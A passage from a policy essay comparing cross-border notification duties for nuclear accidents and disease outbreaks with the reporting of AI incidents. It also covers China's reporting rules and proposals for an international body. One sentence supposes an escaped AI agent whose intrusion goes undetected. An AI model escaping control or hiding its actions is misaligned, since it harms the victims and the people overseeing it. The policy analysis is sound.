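Governments have made binding rules for two other dangers that cross borders. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for safety, a country must "forthwith" notify the states it may affect, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each country names a contact point that is available around the clock.

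States have a mixed record of keeping this duty. Japan was in touch with the IAEA on the day of the tsunami that struck the Fukushima power plant in March 2011. But South Korea complained the next month that it had no warning before the plant's operator discharged contaminated water into the sea. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no country reported a release. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied responsibility. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so even a country that admitted the release could have argued that it had no duty to report it. There is a similar argument over whether OpenAI's incidents were "serious" enough to report.

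The International Health Regulations, which countries revised in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, leave less room for that argument. Officials ask whether an outbreak's effects are serious, whether it is unusual, whether it may spread abroad and whether it may lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of making the assessment. The WHO can also ask a country to verify unofficial reports, and the country should give a first reply within 24 hours.

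That second route mattered on 31 December 2019, when the WHO's office in China learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a statement on a local health commission's website. The WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January 2020 and received it on 3 January, later than the rules allow. South Africa, by contrast, promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021. Within days many countries had barred travellers from southern Africa, against the WHO's advice. Such bans give other governments a reason to delay reporting bad news.

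These well-known cases probably make both systems look worse than they are, because successful routine notifications rarely make the news. But they suggest that a duty to notify is more useful when someone else can detect the danger independently. Instruments at the Swedish plant and the ruthenium monitors detected radioactive releases that a government had not disclosed. No comparable instrument detects an escaped AI agent, and the victim may see only what looks like an ordinary intrusion.

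Another difference is that an American AI developer can often keep an incident to itself, whereas a nuclear plant's operator has to tell its national regulator about an accident, which gives the government something to pass on. A treaty that obliged the United States to notify Kenya would therefore achieve little in the Nairobi case unless American law also obliged the developer to notify the US government.

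### China and the proposals for a global body

In July 2025 China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). China's 2023 rules for generative AI services require providers that find illegal content to stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities. Separate cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report larger incidents and operators of critical infrastructure one hour, compared with 15 days in California.

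Under both sets of rules, reports go to Chinese authorities. Neither requires China to warn a foreign government. Outsiders know little about how often AI developers report or what officials do with the reports. Many leading Chinese models have open weights, so when someone misuses a copy in another country, the developer may have nothing to report.

China isn't a member of the network of AI institutes, so any wider arrangement would need another forum. Finland and Norway have called for an international body to monitor AI safety, with the support of 20 other countries and the EU. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, is pressing for an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The Trump administration opposes international regulation, which it thinks would hold back innovation.

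The G20 includes both the United States and China, which gives the Manchester Compact an advantage if its promise to disclose incidents becomes a duty to tell the countries affected. A reluctant government could accept such a duty more easily than common safety rules, because it could still regulate its developers as it liked. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about far more in 1986, but both signed the nuclear convention that September.
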